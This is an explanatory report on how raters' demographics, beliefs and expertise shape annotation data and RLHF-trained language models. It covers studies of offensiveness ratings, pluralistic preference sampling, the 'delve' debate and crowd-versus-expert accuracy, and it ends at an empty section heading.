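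Xu and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. They built a network that selects which of its parts to use for each prediction, so that different parts can specialise in different kinds of rater. On a large set of toxic comments, it outperformed every model it was compared with for every demographic group. However, the network also received a code identifying each rater, and many of the raters in the test had already appeared in training, so it may have done well partly by learning how those individuals rate.

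Richer personal information doesn't solve the problem either. Henderson and colleagues tried to predict individual commenters' verdicts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters decide who was in the wrong. Their model used what each commenter had written elsewhere on the forum. Given the commenter's five comments most similar to the situation, it was right 71.4% of the time in one set of tests. About 70% of all verdicts clear the person who posted, so always guessing "not at fault" would have been right nearly as often.

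People's inconsistency also limits what any model can achieve. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time.

### A small difference that is almost certain

The two sets of findings can both be correct. Suppose two groups of equal size rate offensiveness on a five-point scale. One group averages 2.9 and the other 3.1, with a standard deviation of 1.0 within each group.

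Each group's average lies 0.1 from the overall average of 3.0, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within groups is 1.0, so group membership explains 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the total variance, which makes it almost useless for predicting one person's rating. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the harsher group gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the milder group only 56% of the time.

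Now collect 5,000 independent ratings from each group. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by luck from one sample to another, is

√(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02

The observed difference of 0.2 is ten standard errors from zero, which rules out chance. A test for a difference between the groups will therefore be highly significant, even though adding group membership to a predictive model won't usefully improve its predictions.

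The example also shows why a rater's identity predicts better than their demographics. Suppose that a quarter of the variance within each group comes from stable differences between people, such as some always being harsher than others, and the rest comes from the particular comment and the rater's mood at the time. Knowing who the rater is then explains up to 26% of the variance, compared with 1% for knowing only their group. This comparison slightly understates the usefulness of demographics, because a model can learn a person's habits only from labels they have already given. For a new rater, the group may be the only information available.

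### Fifty ratings from one person

The calculation assumed 10,000 independent ratings, but ratings in annotation projects are almost never independent, because the same person usually rates dozens or hundreds of items. If one 62-year-old in POPQUORN takes offence easily, they contribute 50 high ratings to the average for people in their early sixties, and a simple analysis counts these as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that age group.

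Suppose the 5,000 ratings per group come from 25 people who give 200 each. With a quarter of the variance due to stable differences between people, the standard error becomes

√(2 × (0.25/25 + 0.75/5,000)) ≈ 0.14

The difference between the groups is still 0.2, but it is now only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so two groups with identical views could easily produce it by chance. More ratings from the same 50 people would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from which people happened to take part.

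The usual way to account for this is a random intercept, which gives each rater their own baseline so that the statistical model compares groups of people rather than groups of ratings. Pei and Jurgens included such a baseline for each comment or email but not for each rater. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the offensiveness analysis with and without rater baselines. Without them, Black raters gave offensiveness scores 0.183 points higher than Asian raters did, with a standard error of 0.045. With them, the difference was 0.187 and the standard error 0.160. This difference and all the others that had been significant were no longer significant once rater baselines were included.

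The new analysis made the racial difference less certain but did not make it disappear, since the estimated gap hardly changed. The true gap between Black and Asian raters could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.50. The standard error grew 3.6 times, so for this comparison the 13,036 ratings carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. With four times as many raters, the standard error would fall to about 0.08, and a gap of 0.19 would be significant again. The table also compares each group with Asian raters, who are few in a sample like this, and does not directly test the wider gap between Black and White raters.

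Some differences between groups remain after accounting for variation among tweets and individual annotators. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed sexism labels on English and Spanish tweets, after excluding the rarest demographic groups from a pool of 725 annotators. Gender and age had significant effects in a simple model, but not once the model included a baseline for each tweet and annotator. Raters living in Africa were still much less likely to call a tweet sexist than raters in Europe, with 0.06 times the odds, while Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of White raters. Many of the African raters were probably Black, so these effects partly offset each other. In the model, a Black rater in Africa has about a third of the odds of a White rater in Europe. The tweet itself mattered far more.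 A tweet with a baseline one standard deviation above average has over 300 times the odds of being labelled sexist that an average tweet has.

### What survives in four datasets

In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues go well beyond POPQUORN, using four datasets of harmful language to examine how rater traits and text features combine to affect ratings. The rater traits include age, gender, race, politics and moral values, depending on the dataset. The text features include the number of slurs, word length and the presence of names. The models contain hundreds of possible effects, including interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Each model has baselines for both raters and items.

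With so many candidates, some would look important by chance. The researchers therefore used Bayesian regression, which combines the data with an assumption made in advance, in this case that most effects are close to zero. This assumption pulls small or uncertain estimates towards zero and leaves large, well-supported ones mostly unchanged. An effect "survives" if zero lies outside the range that, under the model, has a 90% probability of containing the effect.

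| Dataset | Rater traits that survive on their own | Some surviving interactions |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness (262 raters) | None | Age with hateful words; gender with names of people |
| Measuring Hate Speech (1,385 raters) | None | Age with political ideology; education with hedging words |
| D3CODE (4,309 raters, in two halves) | Valuing care for others | Gender with slurs about prostitution; Egypt with length of text |
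| Toxic comments (samples from a pool of 10,958 raters) | Being fine with seeing the comment; wanting it removed | Religion's importance with wanting the comment removed |

In POPQUORN, older raters gave higher offensiveness scores to comments with more hateful words, and younger raters' scores depended less on such words. Averaging over all comments would obscure this age difference, because it is large for some comments and small for others.

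The hate speech data contain a clearer case of effects that cancel out. Older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. A study that looked only at age would find little effect, although age matters a good deal at both ends of the political spectrum. Apparent interactions can also arise by chance. In the same dataset, Hindu raters seemed to react differently to slang and misspellings, but Maurer and colleagues found that these raters had happened to receive more of the comments with unusual spelling and tended to rate those comments as not hateful.

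D3CODE had enough raters for the researchers to split them at random into two halves and analyse each separately. People who care strongly about protecting others from harm rated differently in both halves. No country had an effect of its own in both, though Egypt and China appeared in interactions. Only about 50% of the surviving effects in one half appeared in the other, even though both had the same comments and the same mix of people. A finding about raters' backgrounds from a single, smaller pool therefore has a substantial chance of not replicating.

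For the fourth dataset, of toxic comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, the models covered three samples with about 16% of the data. The only two traits that remained in all three were opinions about the particular comment. Raters who wanted a comment removed rated it as more toxic, and those who were fine with seeing it rated it as less toxic. This adds little about the effect of raters' backgrounds, because asking whether a comment should be removed is close to asking whether it is toxic.

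Maurer and colleagues call their method conservative. It could miss a modest difference between groups even if one existed in all four datasets, especially in POPQUORN, which has 262 raters. Their results are good evidence that no broad demographic trait shifts ratings by a large, uniform amount, but they don't rule out smaller or less uniform effects.

### From offensive posts to chatbot answers

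The clearest differences are between raters with different beliefs, and on contested subjects. Attitudes to racism and free speech, and moral values such as care, predict ratings of offensive posts better than race or gender does. Raters from different regions differ most on comments about religion, gender and sexuality. Within the US, the evidence for differences by race and age is suggestive but comes from too few people, and the evidence for differences by gender alone is the weakest. On factual items, raters differ in how many answers they get right.

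These findings need care when applied to preference data, because raters compare two responses instead of rating one. If older raters find everything 0.3 points more offensive than younger raters do, both groups will still choose the same response. A uniform difference in harshness doesn't affect comparisons, although it does affect ratings on a scale and yes-or-no questions about whether a response is harmful. The interactions, however, can affect comparisons. If older raters react more strongly to hateful words, and one response quotes a slur while the other paraphrases it, the two age groups may well choose differently. Maurer and colleagues' interactions are therefore more informative about preference data than the group averages in POPQUORN.

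The differences in these studies are probably larger than a chatbot developer would see, because of the material the studies used. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments, Davani and colleagues favoured divisive ones, and the DICES conversations came from people who were trying to provoke the chatbot. Most requests to a chatbot are for things like a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, and there is less reason to expect raters from different cultures to disagree about those.

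Studies of hate speech do not measure many of the qualities that chatbot raters judge, such as warmth, bluntness or how readily an assistant agrees with its user. People from different countries may disagree more about these qualities than about insults, but so far there is much less evidence on tone and manners than on offensive posts. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which cultural background, age, gender and personal values all affected how people rated chatbots' responses. Ali and colleagues have compared raters in the US and Germany.

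A small pool of raters can misrepresent the groups they come from. In the worked example, the two groups differed by 0.2 points, and people within a group differed from each other by a standard deviation of 0.5 in their usual harshness. If a developer hired ten people from each group, the ten from the milder group would be harsher on average about 19% of the time. The same would apply to stable individual tastes in chatbot answers. When a few people supply most of the data, the developer may match the public's demographics exactly and still train its model on the quirks of the individuals it hired.

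## Does a skewed pool of raters produce a skewed model?

Models pick up the tastes of the people who rate their answers, but the measured effects are modest. When researchers trained models on feedback from one demographic group at a time, the results differed by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the method of combining conflicting ratings made a larger difference. Raters also can't pass on a preference for a kind of answer they never see. Much of the popular evidence, including the claim that chatbots overuse "delve" because Africans trained them, starts from a resemblance between a model and a group of people, which can have several causes.

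### Weighting the same votes differently

Suppose two groups of raters compare the same two responses. The larger group, with 80% of the raters, prefers A 60% of the time. The smaller group, with the other 20%, prefers A only 10% of the time. The share of all votes that go to A is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

A reward model that fits these votes gives A and B the same score, so the gap is zero. If the developer weights the two groups equally instead, the share becomes

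0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

and the gap is ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ −0.62, in favour of B. No rater has changed their mind.

A pool is skewed only relative to some population, so the developer first has to decide whose preferences the model should reflect. Equal weights represent the chatbot's users better if the smaller group makes up half of them, but if it makes up a fifth, the original pool was already representative.

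The next stage of training can turn a modest gap into a near-certainty. RLHF usually maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and a coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the odds that the model produces A rather than B are

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to produce either response, and β is 0.1, a common value. With a gap of zero, the model still produces A half the time. A gap of −0.62 multiplies the odds of A by about 0.002, so the model produces A roughly once in 500 attempts, even though A got 35% of the weighted votes. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but the formula shows how a change in the mix of raters could change the model much more than it changes the vote.

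### Training on one group at a time

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect directly. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each participant read five prompts, each with a model's response, and rated every response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

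All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke models or expose their biases. One was a question about why Australian women are aggressive and stupid. A small model without safety filtering generated the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Raters probably disagree more about this material than about ordinary requests.

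The paper reports that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, conservatives rated responses about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, which makes the differences sound larger than they are. If women called a response toxic 50% of the time, men would do so 45% of the time. If White participants called a response emotionally aware 50% of the time, Black participants would do so 59% of the time. Germans and Americans did not differ detectably on any of the five qualities.

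The analysis gave each participant their own baseline, but it tested 14 demographic categories on five qualities. Seven of those 70 results looked significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. The difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness is one of the less certain findings, because chance would produce a difference that large in about one of every 100 tests.

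Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of higher- and lower-rated responses without a separate reward model. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses.

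Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity on a 0-to-1 scale than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed emotional awareness about 5 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was nearly as large. The effects were limited to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not detectably change emotional awareness.

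These results don't show that White or liberal raters are better at teaching emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses for emotional awareness, and the same results would appear if its standard were closer to those raters' standard. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but they may share that standard.

The results are also less certain than their consistency across seven models suggests, because all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. The sample included 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Another model trained on those ratings would probably behave similarly, but 138 other Black raters might have given different feedback. Agreement within groups was low. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so no group came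 close to sharing a single view that a model could learn.

### What happens to the dissenters

The researchers also trained models on all the toxicity ratings together, with five ways of handling disagreement.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
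| Use only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote did. The difference between the two methods, 0.084, is more than twice the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains information that majority votes discard. That is plausible, but their majority vote was unusually poor. Each response had about three raters, who chose among five options and disagreed about 85% of the time. When all three gave different answers, as will often happen with five options, the researchers picked one at random. That would explain why majority voting did hardly better than random selection.

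Keeping every rating also left about three times as much training data. That can't fully explain the result, because averaging did nearly as well with only one label per response. An average reflects how far the dissenters were from the other raters, which a majority vote discards. Training on only the unanimous ratings gave the worst results, but those ratings covered only about 260 of the 1,761 responses.

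Small groups lose the most influence under majority voting. In the pool with an 80–20 split, three raters drawn at random all come from the larger group 51% of the time (0.8³). The smaller group makes up a fifth of the pool but supplies two or more of the three raters only about 10% of the time, so it can rarely outvote the larger group.

Other technical choices also mattered. Training on the full five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, while training on ratings reduced to agree or disagree lowered it by 0.198. When training targeted both low toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a method that assigns a numerical reward to each of several sampled responses, lowered it by only 0.020. A developer trying to explain a model's behavior should therefore look at how the ratings were processed as well as who gave them.

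### Whose favourite model?

The mix of raters can also change the result of an evaluation. If A and B are two models instead of two responses, the pool with an 80–20 split ranks them equal, while weighting the two groups equally puts B first.

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, along with their ratings of the responses. Kirk and colleagues found that the models' ranking depended on whose ratings they counted. A chatbot may therefore rank first partly because of who was chosen to rate it.

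Different tastes may not be the only reason model rankings differ between countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) points out that each prompt in PRISM has only one annotator. If people in one country ask about politics and people in another ask for recipes, a model that is good at recipes will rank higher in the second country, even if everyone would judge the same answer alike. The samples are also small. PRISM's 1,500 participants come from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, and half of them had six conversations or fewer.

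### Preferences for answers nobody offers

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If raters see only secular answers, recruiting more religious raters won't reveal the preference for a religious answer, because raters can only show which secular answer they prefer, perhaps for its length or tone.

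Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, investigated how often this happens. They had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposing values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

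Most sets of responses varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

In all five countries, people's choices varied widely around the balanced middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

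Some of the variation between people is probably noise. Each person's scores were based on an average of at most about 14 choices, while each model's were based on all the relevant requests. A person who clicked at random could easily have scored as more traditional than every model. But noise in the human scores can't explain why the models' answers leaned so consistently in one direction.

That lean limits what a model can learn from raters. Developers usually create the responses for a comparison by sampling independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses this way, the set included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, on average across models, and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, a rate of 15% would mean a chance of about 4% per response (1 − 0.96⁴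 ≈ 0.15).

The researchers then simulated an extremely one-sided pool of raters by having GPT-4o compare responses to PRISM prompts and always choose the one that better expressed a particular value, such as tradition. They trained Llama models on these choices. When the responses were sampled independently, the trained models expressed the value better than the originals little more than half the time, which is close to chance. Using responses from 21 different models did not solve this problem. A pool of only traditionalists would therefore have had little influence on these models.

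Their solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely. A single prompt asks one model to write four responses that represent diverse values, so the model can make each response different from those it has already written. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. With this method, fine-tuned models beat the originals at expressing the chosen value around 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o made mistakes as a judge, but it assessed the models in both conditions, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

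However, the method depends on the model's interpretation of "diverse values". Raters still can't choose an outlook that the model leaves out, or one that it portrays so badly that even people who hold it reject the answer.

Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can separate differences in taste from differences in topic in a way they can't with PRISM.

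These findings also affect how far the results of Ali and colleagues apply to commercial chatbots. Their raters saw responses that took opposing views, including patriarchy and equality, so they could easily choose according to their own values. Raters who compare two similar, polite answers from the same chatbot have less opportunity to teach it their values, so the differences between groups would probably be smaller.

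### When a model resembles a group

Older research compared finished models with groups of people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to US opinion poll questions with those of different demographic groups. Models trained with human feedback resembled liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans more than models without such training. Many of OpenAI's early labellers were graduates, so it was natural to suspect that the raters had caused this. In 2024, Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training and found that it created disparities between varieties of English and between the opinions of different countries.

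Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but researchers still look for such resemblances. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small Llama and Qwen models with annotators from around the world who had rated offensive comments. They built a numerical profile of each model from its uncertainty in cases where it chose a label that no human had chosen. They then checked which groups were most common among the quarter of annotators whose profiles were closest to the model's.

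If demographics made no difference, about 25% of each group would fall into that quarter. When Lai and colleagues built the models' profiles from three other datasets, the figure was about 21.5% for young men from sub-Saharan Africa and about 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. They call this pattern robust because it hardly varied between models. But every model was compared with the same annotators, and the African group had 169 members. Chance alone would typically shift the figure for a group that size by about three percentage points. When the profiles came from the annotators' own dataset, the pattern changed from model to model, and one Llama model was closer than average to the young African men.

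Even if a model closely resembled its raters, that would not show that the raters caused the resemblance. A model might sound like an educated American because educated Americans wrote much of the text it learned from. Or the developer might have told raters to favour a certain kind of answer, in which case raters in Manila and Boston could produce much the same data. Lai and colleagues suspect that the original training text is the cause, but they could not test this because all four of their models had already been through later training.

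Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after human feedback, which rules out the original training text as the cause of the change. But the change could still come from the developer's instructions, example answers or safety rules rather than from the raters. The choice of raters can also reflect the developer's tastes, since OpenAI favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers when it chose raters for InstructGPT. Separating these causes requires an experiment that changes only the raters.

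### Did "delve" come from Africa?

The best-known claim about raters' influence is that they caused ChatGPT's overuse of "delve". In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, a Guardian column, Hern (2024) argued that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. On this account, African workers used and rewarded the language they knew, and the model learned to write a little like them.

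The raters' English can explain ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" only if the word is more common in their English and they favour it more than other people would. The evidence on the first point is mixed. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) compared varieties of English, using samples of about a million words for most of them, and found no sign that "delve" and 20 other words ChatGPT overuses were especially common in any one variety.

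In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) checked a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, and Nigeria and Ghana ranked lower. News isn't business English, so this doesn't directly refute Hern, but it gives no reason to single out Africa.

A smaller sample of written Nigerian English points the other way. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) found "delve" about four times as often in that sample as in a sample of US English. But the word appeared only five times in the 400,000 words of Nigerian English, so a couple of writers who like it could account for the result.

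There is better evidence that training after the initial stage makes models overuse certain words. In a second paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts. One version had only its initial training, and the other had also learned from human preferences. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's. The second version had also received other kinds of training, but Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most likely cause.

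They then tested whether people prefer such words. They recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and showed them pairs of abstracts in which one had more of these words than the other. The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

A preference that small could still matter. By the formula for the trained model's odds, with β = 0.1, training could make the wordier version e^(0.096/0.1) ≈ 2.6 times as likely relative to the plainer one.

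It is less clear that the participants really had this preference. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although only about 213 people gave them. A second analysis accounts for differences between participants and between abstracts, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is then only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily be chance. (The very high significance reported for that analysis comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%.)

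Even a solid preference would not show that African English was responsible, because the experiment had no comparison group from Britain or the US. It also did not test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts with the most notorious AI words. They had included "delve" in an earlier study with 201 participants from India, who tended to reject abstracts that used it in the first sentence. By then, many people had heard that the word was a sign of ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of what ChatGPT's raters had preferred.

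Chooi looked for African influence on a model's style more generally. He compared Llama 2, which Meta released before Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform in Nigeria, with Llama 3.1, which came out afterwards. He counted pairs of neighbouring words in the models' output to measure whether later training had moved each model closer to Nigerian or US English. Llama 2 had moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English tends to.

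This is suggestive, but Chooi has no direct evidence that Nigerians worked on Llama 2 and infers it from Meta's likely use of Scale AI. Meta may also have changed much else in its training between the two releases. The Nigerian and American texts may differ in subject and formality, in which case Llama 2 may just have become more formal.

The comparison gives little support to Hern's explanation for "delve". The trained Llama 2 used the word 7 times in about 224,000 word pairs, while Llama 3.1 used it 12 times in about 244,000. If Nigerian raters had been the source, the word should have become rarer without them, although the counts are too small to be conclusive.

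Raters could have spread these words even if the words weren't typical of their national dialect. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text under time pressure may treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. They also note that raters tend to be young, and that almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. If either explanation is right, hurried or young raters would have taught the model much the same vocabulary whether they lived in Ohio or Lagos.

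## How far do crowd judgements fall short of expert ones?

Raters who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one may teach a model to give wrong answers. A buyer of ratings who worries about this can pool several people's answers or hire people who know the subject. On simple language tasks, a handful of crowdworkers can match an expert for very little money. They do much worse at judging translations, specialist science and confident factual claims, where many of them make the same mistake and adding raters doesn't help. But experts are less reliable than their credentials suggest. Physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases in one large medical test, and a 2026 audit found errors in over two-fifths of a set of expert-written physics questions.

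### Four amateurs for one expert

The classic evidence in favour of crowds comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They used Mechanical Turk to collect ten answers per item on five tasks that experts had already labelled. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82. Workers rated the emotions in headlines and the similarity of words, judged whether one sentence followed from another, put events in order and chose the right meaning of "president".

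For the headlines, the researchers measured how closely each person's ratings correlated with the experts' average. A typical expert had a correlation of 0.58 with the other experts, and a single crowdworker had 0.43. Matching one expert took four crowdworkers on average, but only two for anger or sadness and nine for surprise. Even ten crowdworkers did not match an expert on fear.

On the "president" task, the crowd's majority label differed from the expert label in only one of 177 sentences, and in that case the expert label was wrong. It classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine out of ten crowdworkers disagreed.

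Any fluent reader can do these tasks, so many of the mistakes were probably slips. The comparison is also between a group and an individual, and four experts would do better than one expert too.

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose five raters judge whether a statement is true. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least three are right is

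10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four raters are right. A majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, or about 98% of the time with 25 such raters.

If each rater is right 40% of the time, the same calculation shows that the majority would be right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone. A majority of 25 raters would be right only 15% of the time.

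The calculation assumes that raters make errors independently, which they seldom do. Suppose a fifth of the statements are misleading, such as popular medical myths. Each rater is right about 80% of the ordinary statements and 30% of the misleading ones, which still averages 70%. A majority of five is then right about 94% of the ordinary statements but only 16% of the misleading ones, or 79% overall. A thousand raters would reach 80%, and adding more would not help, because the majority would already get nearly every ordinary statement right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

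Snow and colleagues improved on simple voting by testing workers on items with known answers and giving the better ones more weight. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy a gets a vote worth ln(a/(1 − a)). A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a vote worth 2.2, which outweighs the combined votes of two workers who are right 70% of the time, worth 0.85 each. At 50% accuracy a vote is worth nothing, and below 50% it counts against the answer the worker chose. A fuller version raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the ordering of events. However, it still assumes that workers err independently, so it can identify a careless worker but not a mistaken belief that all the workers share.

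A reward model can likewise average out one rater's slips, but it will learn the mistakes that most raters share.

### Translations that looked equally good

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Their judges were bilingual crowdworkers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual people without translation qualifications. It also cites an earlier project in 11 languages, in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little.

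In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) made a much larger comparison at Google, using entries from a 2020 translation contest. For each of two language pairs, they took ten translations of the same news articles, including two or three by humans. Six professionals per language pair marked errors with the whole article in view, and three of them checked each passage. Translations lost 5 points for most major errors and 1 point for most minor ones.

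In the Chinese-to-English contest, crowdworkers ranked a human translation last of nine, but the professionals ranked it first, with 3.62 error points per passage compared with 5.03 for the best machine translation. The human translation accounts for much of the disagreement between the two rankings. Among the eight machine translations alone, the crowd and the professionals put 18 of the 28 pairs in the same order, slightly more than the 14 expected by chance.

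The contest's crowdworkers had compared each translation with another English version and never saw the Chinese, so the format may have been partly to blame. In a fairer test, Freitag and colleagues gave crowdworkers and professionals the same 0-to-6 scale. The professionals again ranked both human translations above the rest. The crowd's averages for all ten translations fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and the human ones ranked second and seventh.

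For English-to-German translation, crowdworkers using this scale ranked two human translations highest but put a third fifth, behind two machine translations. Linguists had deliberately paraphrased the third, and the researchers think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. Most automatic scoring programs matched the professionals' rankings more closely than the contest's own human ratings did.

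### Stories and first impressions

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowdworkers and three English teachers rate 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose output often strayed from the prompt. On a five-point scale of relevance to the prompt, the teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.82 and GPT-2's stories 2.54. Crowdworkers gave GPT-2's stories 3.44, and they gave the human ones 3.71 on two days and 3.46 on a third.

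When crowdworkers saw a human story and a machine story side by side, they rated the human story 3.49 and the machine story 2.70. They could see the difference, but without a comparison they had little idea what deserved a high score, which is a point in favour of preference data.

The experiment can't show how much the teachers' expertise mattered, because they also had more practice at the task and many crowdworkers may not have read the stories properly. The same teachers rated all 400 stories, and they reported needing to rate 10 to 20 before settling on a scale. Each round used new crowdworkers, most of whom rated only one or two stories. On average, 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story, while the teachers took 70 seconds for a human story and 87 for one by GPT-2.

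Inattention to content is a wider problem. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowdworkers whether a person or a machine had written short stories, news articles and recipes. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, which is about chance. Brief training with examples raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55%. The workers' explanations mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content. Some people are far better at spotting machine text, and identifying a text's origin is different from judging its quality. But readers who judge by form will miss factual errors in fluent text.

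### Confident mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously and did not show raters these instructions. The raters, who were Prolific workers, marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a sample of the responses themselves.

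| Tone of the response | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, where the crowd found the fewest. The researchers' percentages are rough, since 24.6% is apparently 14 responses out of 57, and the researchers knew what they expected to find. But neither problem could plausibly explain the difference between 2% and 25%.

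More raters wouldn't help here, because they share the same trust in a confident tone. Responses that one group of raters found more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores from another group, with a correlation of 0.68. It is unclear which causes which, but a reward model trained on such scores could easily learn to favour confidence. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with human feedback, did sound more assertive than other models of the same rated quality, though the models differed in many other ways.

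### Half an hour with a search engine

Careful checking would catch some of these errors, but it doesn't help much with specialist questions. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts identified in hindsight. Highly skilled people from outside the field could use the web and spent over half an hour per question on average, but they got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

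A vote among these non-experts would often have failed. On the 198 questions in the "Diamond" subset, both experts were right and most of the non-experts were wrong. GPQA was designed to have such a gap, so its results show how wide the gap can get, not how wide it usually is. Still, a generalist rating medical advice for a vendor is in much the same position as GPQA's non-experts, and probably has less time.

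### Trained writers and general readers

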